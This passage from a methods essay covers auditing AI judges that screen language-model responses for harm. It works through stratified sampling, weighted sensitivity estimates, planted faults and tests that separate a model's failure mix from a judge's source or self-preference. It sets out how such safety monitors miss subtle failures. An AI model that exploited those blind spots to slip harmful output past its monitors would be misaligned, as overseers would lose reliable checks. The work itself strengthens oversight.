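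These figures are a rough measure of each model's mix of failures. DeepSeek's 50% comes from four errors. The judge also decided what counted as an error, so if it missed more of one kind, the table would understate that kind. Shen and colleagues report the judge's agreement with clinicians by model and by task type, but not by type of difficulty, so we can't tell whether the judge had more trouble catching errors about contradictions.

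A more worrying possibility is that stronger or further-trained models make errors that are harder to spot. A judge would then overrate the models that evaluators most need to check. Wen and colleagues studied this question with human evaluators in 2024, but an AI judge may miss different errors than people do.

The evidence on whether stronger models' responses are harder for AI judges to assess is thin and inconsistent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge on average. Fiedler's results point the other way. Gemma was larger than Qwen and slightly more accurate in all four subjects, and the judges usually caught fewer of its wrong answers, but the gap was clear only in engineering, with one judge. With only one pair of models, we can't tell whether such gaps come from strength or from other differences between Gemma and Qwen. The four models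 in the audit come from three families, and screening had already removed the failures most relevant to the question.

Further training can change how often a model fails at a particular task. In the medical study, a version of Qwen3-8B with additional medical training got 20 of the 40 contradictory cases wrong, compared with 14 for the original. These counts don't measure how easy the errors were to notice.

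Studies with planted faults show that judges miss some kinds of failure more than others, and Fiedler's engineering results show a judge missing more of one model's failures than another's. It remains unproven that the mix of failures explains the differences in judge error. None of these studies sorts two models' own failures by kind without relying on the judge and then checks whether the gap in sensitivity shrinks when failures of the same kind are compared.

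In Ghafouri's hospital study, judges' average recall ranged from 49% for the hardest type of error to 99% for the easiest. If Mistral Large's recall varied by the same 50 points across types of engineering error, and it otherwise judged both models' answers alike, error mix could explain the full 15.9-point gap only if at least 32% of Gemma's wrong answers would have to change type to match Qwen's mix. That is a large difference for two models answering the same questions, though not an absurd one. A smaller difference could explain part of the gap, with writing style or source preference explaining the rest.

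## Choosing strata and sampling responses for expert labels

Severity and subtlety are properties of failures, and nobody knows which responses are failures until experts have labelled them. An evaluator therefore has to choose responses for labelling by features she can already see, then sort the failures by severity and subtlety once the labels are in.

A random sample may contain very few failures of some kinds. In the worked example, models A and B each gave 2,000 responses, including 200 failures. If experts read 300 random responses from each model, they would find about 30 failures per model. About 18 of B's failures would be subtle, but only about 3 of A's would be, which is far too few to estimate how often the judge catches A's subtle failures.

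### Features to sort by

An evaluator divides responses into groups, called strata, to decide how many responses from each group the experts read and to compare the judge's sensitivity between groups. A feature can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the other, depending partly on when the evaluator learns its value for each response.

| Feature | When the evaluator learns it | Use in choosing responses | Use in comparing sensitivity |
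|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt category, type of test | Before any response | Gives every model the same coverage | Shows differences between topics, but not between blatant and subtle failures on one topic |
| Length, format | After the response | Brings in unusual responses | Shows whether sensitivity varies with presentation |
| Judge's score, disagreement among judges | After the judges have run | Points to likely misses | Almost none |
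| Severity, subtlety | After expert labelling | None | Shows which kinds of failure the judge misses |

The judge's score needs the most care. Many judges give each response a number, and the evaluator flags everything above a cut-off such as 0.5. The score helps in choosing what the experts read, because failures just below the cut-off were nearly flagged. It is useless for comparing the judge's sensitivity across models, because within score bands that sensitivity is by definition 100% above the cut-off and 0% below it for every model.

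An uninformative score wastes labels but does not bias the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence only to divide its outputs into groups, and explains that the estimate is valid because people label a random sample from each group and the analysis weights each group by its size.

Where the bands are placed affects efficiency. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides responses by the judge's confidence into bins of equal size. When failures are rare, this can group very different responses together. If an evaluator sorted A's responses by harm score into five equal bins, the top bin would contain all 182 flagged responses and 218 unflagged ones. A better division has one boundary at the flagging cut-off and another below it, separating middling scores from very low ones.

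A judge's written comments can also help find missed failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 220 conversations in one set, even though the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and ignored the judge's notes. A note doesn't prove that something went wrong, but when expert time is limited, it makes sense to sample conversations with notes more heavily.

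Disagreement between judges is useful in the same way, since at least one of them must be wrong. Experts also need to read some responses that every judge considered harmless, because most pairs of monitors in Karne's study missed the same requests more often than expected by chance.

### Why labels on flagged responses are not enough

Doctors are less likely to order coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries, for a patient whose heart scan looks normal. If a study of the scan includes only patients who had both tests, it leaves out many of the people whose disease the scan missed. This omission, called verification bias, makes the scan look more sensitive than it is.

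Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give an example from single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), which maps blood flow in the heart. In one study, correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised the estimated specificity from 13% to 67%. The correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, takes the rate of disease among patients with a normal scan who had angiography and applies it to everyone with a normal scan. It assumes that doctors did not choose the sicker patients in that group for angiography. Doctors may well do so, but an evaluator of AI systems can satisfy the assumption by choosing unflagged responses at random for expert labels.

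*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a safety audit, is an extreme case of selective checking because people labelled only responses that a screening judge had flagged. The labels can show the judge's precision but not its sensitivity, because nobody read the unflagged responses, which include every failure the judge missed. The judge scored responses from 0 to 1 and flagged those above 0.5. Labelling a random sample from just below that cut-off would probably have revealed some misses without using up the budget on plain refusals.

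The two models in the worked example show how little precision reveals about sensitivity.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 182 | 127 |
| Failures among them | 164 | 109 |
| Precision | 90% | 86% |
| Unflagged responses | 1,818 | 1,873 |
| Failures among them | 36 | 91 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 54.5% |

Experts who read only the flagged responses would learn only the first three rows. They would find that the judge was slightly less precise on B, but not that it had missed two and a half times as many of B's failures as of the other model's. If the evaluator calculated sensitivity from these labels alone, she would get 100% for both models.

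Adding an equal number of random unflagged responses barely helps if she then gives every label equal weight. Experts would find about 4 failures among 182 of A's unflagged responses and about 6 among 127 of B's. The apparent sensitivities, 98% for A and 95% for B, would be far too high because half of the labelled responses are flagged, compared with less than a tenth of each model's output.

The failure mix estimated from flagged responses is also wrong. Subtle failures make up 60% of B's failures but only 44% of those the judge caught (48 of 109). For A, they make up 10% of all failures and 5% of those caught. An evaluator relying on the flagged responses would underestimate how differently the models fail, because the judge missed many of the subtle failures that distinguish them.

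Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. This could happen if experts labelled the flagged responses and a second AI judge labelled the unflagged ones. The second judge would probably miss many of the same subtle failures as the first, and the evaluator would then count them as harmless responses that the first judge had labelled correctly.

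### What it costs to find the misses

If experts read 400 random unflagged responses from each model, they would find about 8 of A's 36 missed failures and about 19 of B's 91. At least 95% of the responses they read would be harmless.

If they also labelled every flagged response, the estimated sensitivity would usually be between 0.74 and 0.92 for A and between 0.46 and 0.66 for B. This is enough to show that the judge catches more of A's failures, because the gap in this example is unusually large. There would be too few misses of each kind to show why, since A's 8 misses would include about 1 blatant, 4 partial and 3 subtle failures.

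Smaller samples can be misleading. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied document searches, such as those lawyers run before a trial. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. In one of his examples, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and leaves another 3,000 among the 100,000 it does not return, so the true recall is 25%. If reviewers read 100 returned and 100 unreturned documents, the estimated recall averages 31%. About one time in twenty, they find no relevant documents in the unreturned sample, and the estimate is 100%.

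Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a perverse incentive to read fewer unreturned documents, because they are then less likely to find a miss. Reporting an interval with the estimate removes much of that incentive, but the usual normal approximation often makes the interval too narrow. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that models the number of relevant documents in each part separately.

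### A sampling procedure

An evaluator can reduce the cost of expert labeling by reading more of the responses that are likely to be misses, as long as she records how she chose them.

1. Divide the responses by model, prompt category and judge-score band, with separate bands for flagged responses, unflagged ones with middling scores and unflagged ones with low scores.
2. Draw a random sample from every cell, at a higher rate where unflagged responses have middling scores.
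3. Include some random responses from the lowest band, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.
4. Record the probability with which each response entered the sample.
5. Remove the model's name and the judge's verdict, shuffle the responses, and have experts label each one and grade the severity and subtlety of every failure.
6. Weight each labelled response by the inverse of its sampling probability.

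Some recent audits of judges use parts of this design. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) drew 15 items from each of nine models for every score it checked, and spread each model's items across the judge's output levels. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, drew 240 of 1,440 outputs, stratified by task type, difficulty and automatic score. It kept outputs that scored zero because a judge's mistakes matter most there.

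In both audits, the people checking the outputs saw neither the judge's result nor the model's identity. EvoCowork also withheld file names that could reveal which system had produced the work. Pavlou and colleagues explain that hiding the test result matters in medicine because a positive result can lead a reader to search the reference images more carefully for disease. An expert may likewise look harder for harm after seeing a flag from the judge, and read less closely when there is none. Hiding the model's identity is harder because some experts will recognise its style.

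Experts should label more responses from the strata where the judge's score predicts their labels poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that unequal sampling rates save the most human reviews when a judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. If the judge is about equally good in every stratum, sampling them all at the same rate is nearly as efficient.

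### Weighting the labels

For each labelled response i, let π_i be the probability that the evaluator chose it for labelling. Let y_i be 1 if the expert calls it a failure and 0 otherwise, and let f_i be 1 if the judge flagged it and 0 otherwise. The estimate for one model is then

estimated sensitivity = Σ (f_i × y_i / π_i) ÷ Σ (y_i / π_i)

with both sums running over that model's labelled responses. The bottom sum estimates the number of failures among all the model's responses, and the top sum estimates how many of these the judge flagged. A response that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times. To estimate sensitivity to subtle failures, the evaluator includes only the subtle ones in both sums.

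Suppose that in one prompt category, 273 of model B's unflagged responses have middling scores and 1,600 have low ones. The experts read all the flagged responses, a third of the middling band and a fifth of the low band.

| Score band | Responses | Read by experts | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 127 | 127 | 109 | 1 | 109 |
| Unflagged, middling score | 273 | 91 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
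| Unflagged, low score | 1,600 | 320 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 2,000 | 538 | 135 | | 199 |

The estimated sensitivity is 109/199, or about 0.55, close to the true value of 0.545. Without the weights, the estimate would be 109/135, or about 0.81. This is almost exactly the judge's true sensitivity for model A, so the gap between the models would seem to disappear.

If the experts had skipped the lowest band, weighting could not have corrected for the omission. The evaluator would have counted only 169 failures and estimated the sensitivity at 0.64. She would also have missed the failures that the judge rated least suspicious, which may well include the subtlest.

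Sampling by band makes a modest but worthwhile reduction in the number of responses experts need to read. With 411 unflagged responses read, the 95% interval for sensitivity over these 2,000 responses runs from about 0.48 to 0.64. A simple random sample would need about 540 for the same precision. The reduction would be larger if the judge's scores separated the misses from the harmless responses more cleanly, and there would be none if the scores didn't separate them at all.

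Precision within one judge verdict needs no weights if every response with that verdict had the same chance of selection. The human audit in *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, oversampled items that the judge had labeled irrelevant or partly relevant. The weights cancel in the judge's precision among items it labeled relevant, but any figure that combines the judge's categories, such as sensitivity, requires them.

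Weights can make a very large difference when positives are rare. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) reduced two large test sets of bank transactions to a few thousand cases each, with one money-laundering transaction for every two legitimate ones. A model that flags every transaction has a precision of 33% on either reduced set. In one of the full sets, 0.12% of transactions are illicit, so the same model's precision is 0.12%. Weighting the results from the corresponding reduced set recovers that figure.

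They also concentrated the sampling on legitimate transactions that other classifiers had rated as suspicious. For the classifiers they tested, this lowered the typical error in F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, from 4.4–7.4 percentage points to 2.6 or less. But the average 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide. Unlike evaluators of harmful responses, they already knew the true labels, so they could keep every illicit transaction.

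### Hard cases and representative cases

Weighting requires the evaluator to know how likely each response was to be sampled. Audits that simply collect difficult cases usually don't meet this requirement, and their figures can differ greatly from those for ordinary cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) ran both kinds of audit on one automatic scorer.

Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The scorer classified each reply by whether it made an unfounded claim about the invented subject, using fixed rules for clear replies and a language model for ambiguous ones. In one of the six prompt conditions, a neutral follow-up asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it to answer. The hard-case audit covered 550 replies and oversampled the pressure conditions and ambiguous replies. The representative audit covered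 288 replies, with 8 from each model in each condition.

In the neutral condition, the scorer's precision was 0.667 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.83) in the hard-case audit and 0.958 (0.80 to 0.99) in the representative one. The intervals overlap slightly because each is based on only about two dozen flagged replies. Over all conditions, F1 was 0.669 in the hard-case audit and 0.916 in the representative one. Crayton recommends separate samples for finding failures and for estimating how common they are. One sample can serve both purposes if the evaluator records the sampling probabilities. An evaluator who only wants examples of a judge's mistakes can choose replies in any way.

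The F1 of 0.916 also hid differences between conditions. The false-positive rate was 2.6% in one (1 of 38 replies without an unfounded claim) and 33.3% in another (7 of 21). Some of this range may be due to chance, since a test of whether all six conditions had the same rate gave a p-value of 0.105. The representative audit provides much less information about sensitivity because it contained only four misses, three of them in one condition.

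Crayton's study shows how choosing an audit sample and pooling groups can mislead. Its groups are prompt conditions, so it isn't evidence that a judge's errors differ between models. Another language model produced the reference labels and a second one checked some of them, so the study also isn't evidence that human experts would have agreed with the labels.

It does suggest a simpler design for an evaluator who only wants the difference between two harm rates. Crayton took 300 pairings of a model with a question and had the AI raters label the replies under several conditions. The scorer found unfounded claims 9.3 points more common when the prompt expressed certainty about the model's knowledge than when it was neutral, while the main rater found a difference of 2.3 points. The scorer had overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). This calculation needs no estimate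 of sensitivity or specificity.

Correcting the scorer's counts worked less well. For a different pair of conditions, the rater's own labels gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8). The Rogan-Gladen correction, using 48 labelled replies per condition from the representative audit, gave 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7).

Experts could label both models' answers to the same random prompts and compare the harm rates directly, but the result would be imprecise when failures are rare. At a harm rate of 10%, 300 prompts would give about 30 failures per model, and the difference between the harm rates would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The sample would also be too small to show much about which kinds of failure the judge misses.

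### How many failures a comparison needs

To compare sensitivities, what counts is the number of true failures with expert labels. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The factor 7.85 gives 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 failures per group. Crayton reached nearly the same number, 292 negative replies per condition, for a 10-point difference in false-positive rates between about 20% and 30%.

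The last column of the table gives the number of randomly sampled responses that experts would have to read from each model if a tenth of its responses are failures.

| Sensitivities compared | Failures per group | Responses to read per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 and 0.545 | 41 | 410 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 79 | 790 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 1,090 | 10,900 |

The gap between A and B is therefore easy to detect, but detecting a 10-point gap would require more failures than either model produced. Oversampling likely failures reduces the reading, but the formula is then only a rough guide because the failures no longer have equal weights.

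These numbers are a strong reason to compare only a few broad groups. Three levels of severity, three of subtlety and four prompt categories make 36 groups per model. With 290 failures in each, the evaluator would need 10,440 failures per model, even if they were spread evenly. Dividing failures only into subtle and not subtle would require 580. If a group has only five failures and the judge catches four, the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity in that group runs from about 38% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use.

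Sampling cells can be finer than the groups being compared, because the weighted sums combine them again. Two models, four prompt categories and three score bands make 24 sampling cells, and most of these need only a few labelled responses. EvoCowork took at least two outputs from every score band that contained any. If a cell has only one labelled response, the evaluator can't estimate how much responses vary within it.

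The evaluator should also choose which groups to compare before seeing any labels. If the judge treats all failures alike and she tries 12 unrelated ways of dividing them, there is a 46% chance that at least one comparison will look significant at the 5% level. Broad groups fixed in advance may hide a real difference within a group, as happened when the earlier example combined partial and subtle failures. She can still explore finer divisions, but she should check any differences she finds on new labels.

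### Planting failures

A researcher can get more failures of a rare kind by creating them. Subtle failures make up 6% of B's responses and 1% of A's, so experts would have to read about 4,800 random responses from B, or 29,000 from A, to find 290. Planting a known fault in each of 290 harmless responses takes far less work and also provides a fault-free version of each response for comparison.

Planted failures can show how sensitive the judge is to each kind of fault, but not how often a model commits it. Ghafouri planted all 60 wrong-patient errors in the clinical study. A rule-based checker flagged only nine of 587 unaltered runs that had passed the benchmark's own grader. In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that justified this. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well AI agents trace the causes of faults in data systems, found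 no overlap between the families of its planted faults and those of ten real incidents.

The judge's precision on a planted set also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researcher chose how many responses would be faulty. Ghafouri calculated that 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained a fault, and 63% would be correct if 5% did.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones of the same general kind. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two in hardware design code. Twelve language models reviewed two versions of 42 designs, one with a real bug that another language model had introduced while writing the code and one with a planted bug. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. The paper suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code that a model generated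 to look right.

The gap was wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested automatic checks on answers drawn from databases. Checks that relied on a language model led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of answers that were wrong to begin with. A difference in the mix of errors may explain part of this gap. The figures for planted errors are somewhat inflated, because the system was already withholding at least a third of the answers before anyone planted an error in them.

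However, real faults are not always harder. In DataTrace, two of the three models identified the causes of real incidents more often than the causes of planted faults (70% versus 43% for the best model), but ten real incidents are too few to generalize from.

The share of planted cases in a test set can determine which method ranks first. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined methods for finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong, using a test set in which 66.3% of the failures were planted. The most accurate method would have lost first place if that share had been below 63%. A simple word-frequency classifier beat GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on planted failures but lost to it on natural ones, and the two were level overall.

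An evaluator can still combine planted and real failures by using the planted ones to estimate the judge's sensitivity to each kind of failure and the weighted expert labels to estimate each model's failure mix. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose the judge catches 60% of planted subtle failures but only 40% of real ones, and the other figures are correct. The estimated sensitivity is then 0.84 for A and 0.665 for B, instead of 0.82 and 0.545. The estimated gap is 17.5 points instead of 27.5, because the error mainly affects B, which has more subtle failures. About 50 real subtle failures with expert labels would usually be enough to detect a 20-point difference between the judge's catch rates on planted and real failures.

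## Telling a different failure mix from a judge's preference

After experts have labelled a sample of responses and graded how subtle each failure is, an evaluator can investigate why the judge catches more of one model's failures than the other's. She first counts the failures the judge caught, by model and kind of failure. The counts in the original example are as follows.

| Kind of failure | Caught, model A | Caught, model B | Gap (points) |
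|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 114 of 120 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 |
| Partial | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 0 |
| Subtle | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 0 |
| All | 164 of 200 (82%) | 109 of 200 (54.5%) | 27.5 |

The 27.5-point gap disappears within every row, so the mix of failures explains it. If a gap had remained within the rows, either the judge had a source preference or the rows were too coarse, with one model's "subtle" failures harder to see than the other's. The table alone wouldn't show which explanation was correct.

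Real counts are noisier than these. Even if experts labelled all 400 failures, the 95% margins on the three zero gaps would be about 10, 16 and 23 percentage points. The margin is widest for subtle failures because A has only 20 of them. So a gap that is "not significant" in one row is weak evidence that the judge treats the models alike.

Combining the rows gives a more precise answer. A test that Mantel and Haenszel introduced in biostatistics in 1959 does this, and educational testers later adopted it to find exam questions that are harder for one group than for equally able people in another. As *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains, the test builds a separate table for each level of ability and adds up the differences. For a judge, the kinds of failure take the place of the ability levels. The matching summary measure is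 the common odds ratio:

Σ (A caught × B missed ÷ n) ÷ Σ (A missed × B caught ÷ n)

where n is the number of failures in a row and both sums run over the rows. If we ignore kind, the odds of catching one of A's failures are 3.8 times the odds for one of B's. The common odds ratio within kinds is 1.0, with a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 1.8. A moderate preference in either direction is still possible, but the evidence for one has gone.

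An evaluator who compares many models, or many kinds of failure, will find some large gaps by chance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses the Mantel-Haenszel method to look for questions in a safety benchmark that behave differently for different groups of models. To set a cut-off that allows for chance gaps, it simulates data in which no question differs between the groups, records the largest apparent difference in each simulation, and takes the 95th percentile of these maximums. The same procedure would work for a table of judge errors.

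### A logistic model of the judge's flags

Logistic regression makes the same comparison and allows for more features. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend it for medical tests when a characteristic has several levels or varies continuously. Let p be the chance that the judge flags a true failure. The model is

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b·B + c_k + d_k·B

where B is 1 for model B's failures and 0 for model A's, and k is the kind of failure. Blatant failures are the baseline, so c and d are zero for them. The table gives each coefficient's value for the original, even-handed judge. The last column is for a judge that also catches 54 of B's 60 partial failures and 91 of its 120 subtle ones.

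| Coefficient | What it measures | Even-handed judge | Judge stricter on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Log odds of catching A's blatant failures | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| b | Difference between B and A on blatant failures | 0 | 0 |
| c, partial | Difference between partial and blatant failures, for A | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| c, subtle | Difference between subtle and blatant failures, for A | −3.35 | −3.35 |
| d, partial | How much the gap between B and A changes from blatant to partial | 0 | 1.35 |
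| d, subtle | How much the gap between B and A changes from blatant to subtle | 0 | 1.55 |

The term b measures the judge's preference only for the baseline kind of failure. In the last column, b is zero even though the judge is far stricter on most of B's failures. To test whether the judge is even-handed within the recorded kinds, the evaluator has to test b and both d terms together. Testing the d terms alone only checks whether the gap is the same size for every kind, so a judge that was equally lenient on everything B wrote would pass.

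If she leaves out the kind of failure altogether, b becomes −1.34 for the even-handed judge and looks like a strong preference. Elie and Coste found something similar in their smear-test data. The test's specificity was 91% among women of European origin and 81% among other women, but origin dropped out of the regression once it included viral status, study setting and age, as did smoking and education. Elie and Coste also warn that tests of interaction terms have little power, so a d that is not significant may still be large. They put ill and healthy women in one regression and got results for smoking that they call "paradoxical". Fitting separate regressions to the failures and the harmless responses avoids this problem.

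In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute also recommend regression for auditing judges. They model each score using the grader, human or AI, and the language model that wrote the response. An interaction between the two is meant to show whether a grader favours a particular model, but it would also appear in the original example, where the judge treats each kind of failure the same whichever model produced it, yet undercounts B's failures by more than A's. A second AI judge that was better at spotting subtle failures would have a smaller difference between its undercounts, so the first judge would seem to favour B. The interaction can indicate preference only if the regression also accounts for the kind of failure. Their framework allows such terms, and one of their examples includes response length.

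In practice, a judge's strictness does sometimes depend on the kind of case. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which compares AI and human raters of hate speech, estimates how much stricter or more lenient each AI rater is on a particular question than its overall strictness predicts. The largest disagreements suggest that the AI raters applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly than people did, but read the questions about severe content more literally. A single figure for overall strictness would blend these tendencies.

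### Equal totals can hide a preference

The judge in the table's last column catches 19 + 54 + 91 = 164 of B's 200 failures, or 82%, the same as for A. But it catches 90% of B's partial failures and 70% of A's, and 76% of B's subtle failures and 40% of A's. The totals match because B's mix of failures is harder to catch, which offsets the judge's higher catch rates for B. An evaluator who compared only the totals would miss both differences.

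In Kitagawa's decomposition, B's subtler mix of failures lowers the judge's sensitivity to them by 18.5 points relative to A's, and the judge's stricter treatment of B raises it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. The Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the models within each kind of failure, gives a p-value of about 0.0001 if experts have labelled every failure. The test works well here because the judge is never more lenient on B. If the judge were stricter on B's subtle failures and more lenient on its blatant ones, the differences could cancel in this test too, and only the separate rows or the d terms would reveal them.

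The comparison of harm rates happens to be correct here, since the judge flags 9.1% of each model's responses, but it won't stay correct if the mix of failures changes. Suppose a new version of B still fails on 10% of prompts but has A's mix. The judge would catch about 92% of those failures and flag 10.1% of the responses, so B would seem more harmful than before, although its harm rate hadn't changed.

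### The wrong strata can imitate a preference

In a variant of the even-handed judge example, nobody has graded subtlety, and the evaluator sorts failures by harm category instead. Half of each model's failures concern fraud and half concern medical advice. In each category, A has 60 blatant, 30 partial and 10 subtle failures, while B has 10 blatant, 30 partial and 60 subtle failures.

| Harm category | Sensitivity, model A | Sensitivity, model B |
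|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 82% | 54.5% |
| Medical advice | 82% | 54.5% |

The gap is as large within each category as it was overall, so by the rule for reading such tables, the judge seems to favour B. But splitting the failures into ten categories would not remove the gap if the models' failures differed in subtlety within all ten. The gap's consistency shows only that whatever separates the models is present in every category, which doesn't strengthen the case against the judge.

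Careless grading of subtlety has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the experts mistake a quarter of the subtle failures for partial ones. The "partial" row then contains 65 of A's failures and 90 of B's. The judge catches 44 of A's (68%) and 54 of B's (60%). The experts' mistakes create this gap of nearly 8 points.

Strata can also differ in features other than the one used to define them. Mohammadi divided planted faults by whether they changed the outcome of a customer's case. The judge that read only the final reply flagged 84% of the faults that changed the outcome and 45% of those that did not. When its flags on the matching fault-free runs were subtracted, the remaining difference came entirely from two of the six fault types, one in each group. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of changing the outcome from the effect of the fault type.

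The same ambiguity arises in research on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own model's answers. A judge that often votes for its own answers may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate justified votes from unjustified ones. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. Unjustified votes persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

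Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that this still leaves another explanation. A judge that couldn't solve a question may vote almost at random when grading answers to it. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured how often the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that. Votes for the replacement can't be self-preference, so they counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first rate exceeded the second.

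Over 37,448 comparisons, the excess was 10.4% of the self-preference that the usual method would have reported, but it varied widely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 67.6%, 17.1 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When GPT-4 judged news summaries from one dataset, it gave its own inferior summaries 17.8 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries.

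The 10.4% comes from votes between pairs of answers, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a gap between harm judges would remain after a similar check. The matching is also coarse, because two answers can both lose to the reference for different reasons. When Roytburg and colleagues kept only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, they got consistent results but with larger standard errors. An evaluator who divides failures more finely will also get larger standard errors.

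### Planting the same fault in both models' responses

If a gap remains within the recorded kinds of failure, the evaluator can test it by choosing prompts that both models answered harmlessly and planting the same fault in both answers, such as a sentence recommending ten times the right dose. The judge then reads the altered and unaltered versions separately. Because the fault is identical, a difference in detection can't be explained by one model failing more subtly than the other.

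Suppose the judge flags 3 of 150 unaltered responses from each model. If it flags 63 of the altered responses from each, the surrounding text doesn't seem to affect whether the judge catches this fault. The gap among real failures then probably comes from a feature that the strata missed. If the judge flags 63 of A's altered responses but 33 of B's, the same fault is easier for it to overlook in B's writing. This 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, which comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt will usually narrow.

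Such a gap fits the definition of source preference, but it need not mean that the judge recognises the author. The gap may arise because B writes longer answers or puts the dose in a list where it is easy to miss. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges responded to a text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the judge, whether or not they had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity, so a preference for familiar text can look like a preference for its own. To separate style from identity, the evaluator can rewrite both answers in one style, or keep the text fixed and change only the author's name shown to the judge.

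The planted fault must have the same wording in both sets, because versions of one fault can differ as much in difficulty as Mohammadi's invented promises did. It must also fit its surroundings equally well in both sets. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply gave the right one, which gave a judge that read the steps an extra clue. By contrast, a real language-model agent stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. If a planted sentence contradicts the rest of A's answer but not B's, the judge may catch it more often in A's for that reason alone.

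The judge should read both models' responses in the same session. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later on newer serving software, its verdict changed on 111 of 400 runs, even though the model and prompt wording were the same. An evaluator who ran the judge on A in August and on B in October could mistake such a change for a preference by the judge.

### Corrections and what they assume

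The strata can improve the Rogan-Gladen correction for a comparison in two ways. One is to apply the correction separately within groups of prompts and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the prompts. This assumes the judge's error rates are the same for both models within each group.

Correcting within each group works when the models differ in how often they fail in each group. Suppose the models answer 1,000 direct requests and 1,000 indirect ones, and the judge catches 90% of failures on direct requests and 50% on indirect ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A fails on 160 direct and 40 indirect requests, and B on 40 direct and 160 indirect. A single pooled correction gives 11.7% for A and 8.3% for B. Correcting within each group gives A 16% on direct requests and 4% on indirect ones, and the reverse for B, so both average 10%. But this doesn't help in the example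 with fraud and medical advice. It gives 12.0% and 8.0%, the same as the pooled correction, because the models fail in different ways within each group.

The other way is to standardise the judge's sensitivity to each model's mix of failures. The evaluator pools both models' labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity to each kind of failure, then takes an average for each model, weighted by its shares of blatant, partial and subtle failures. She needs representative labels from each model to estimate the shares, and has to assume that the judge is equally likely to catch a failure of a given kind whichever model produced it.

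With such labels, she could also calculate the judge's sensitivity for that model directly, but standardising can be much more precise. With 40 labelled failures from B, the direct estimate has a margin of error of about 15 points. If she already knows from many other models' labels how often the judge catches each kind of failure, the margin falls to about 6 points, because she needs the 40 failures only to estimate B's mix.

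The same assumption allows a correction that takes less expert time, because experts read only the flagged responses. Suppose they find that the judge caught 19 blatant, 42 partial and 48 subtle failures from B. Dividing each count by the judge's sensitivity to that type of failure gives 19/0.95 + 42/0.70 + 48/0.40 = 200 failures, the correct total. But if the judge caught only 20% of B's subtle failures, it would have caught 24, and the same calculation would give 140, an error that experts couldn't detect from the flagged responses alone.

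Prediction-powered inference avoids assumptions about kinds altogether. It adjusts the judge's flag rate by the judge's error in a random labelled sample of the same model's responses:

harm rate = judge's flag rate over all responses + (expert harm rate − judge's flag rate) in the labelled sample

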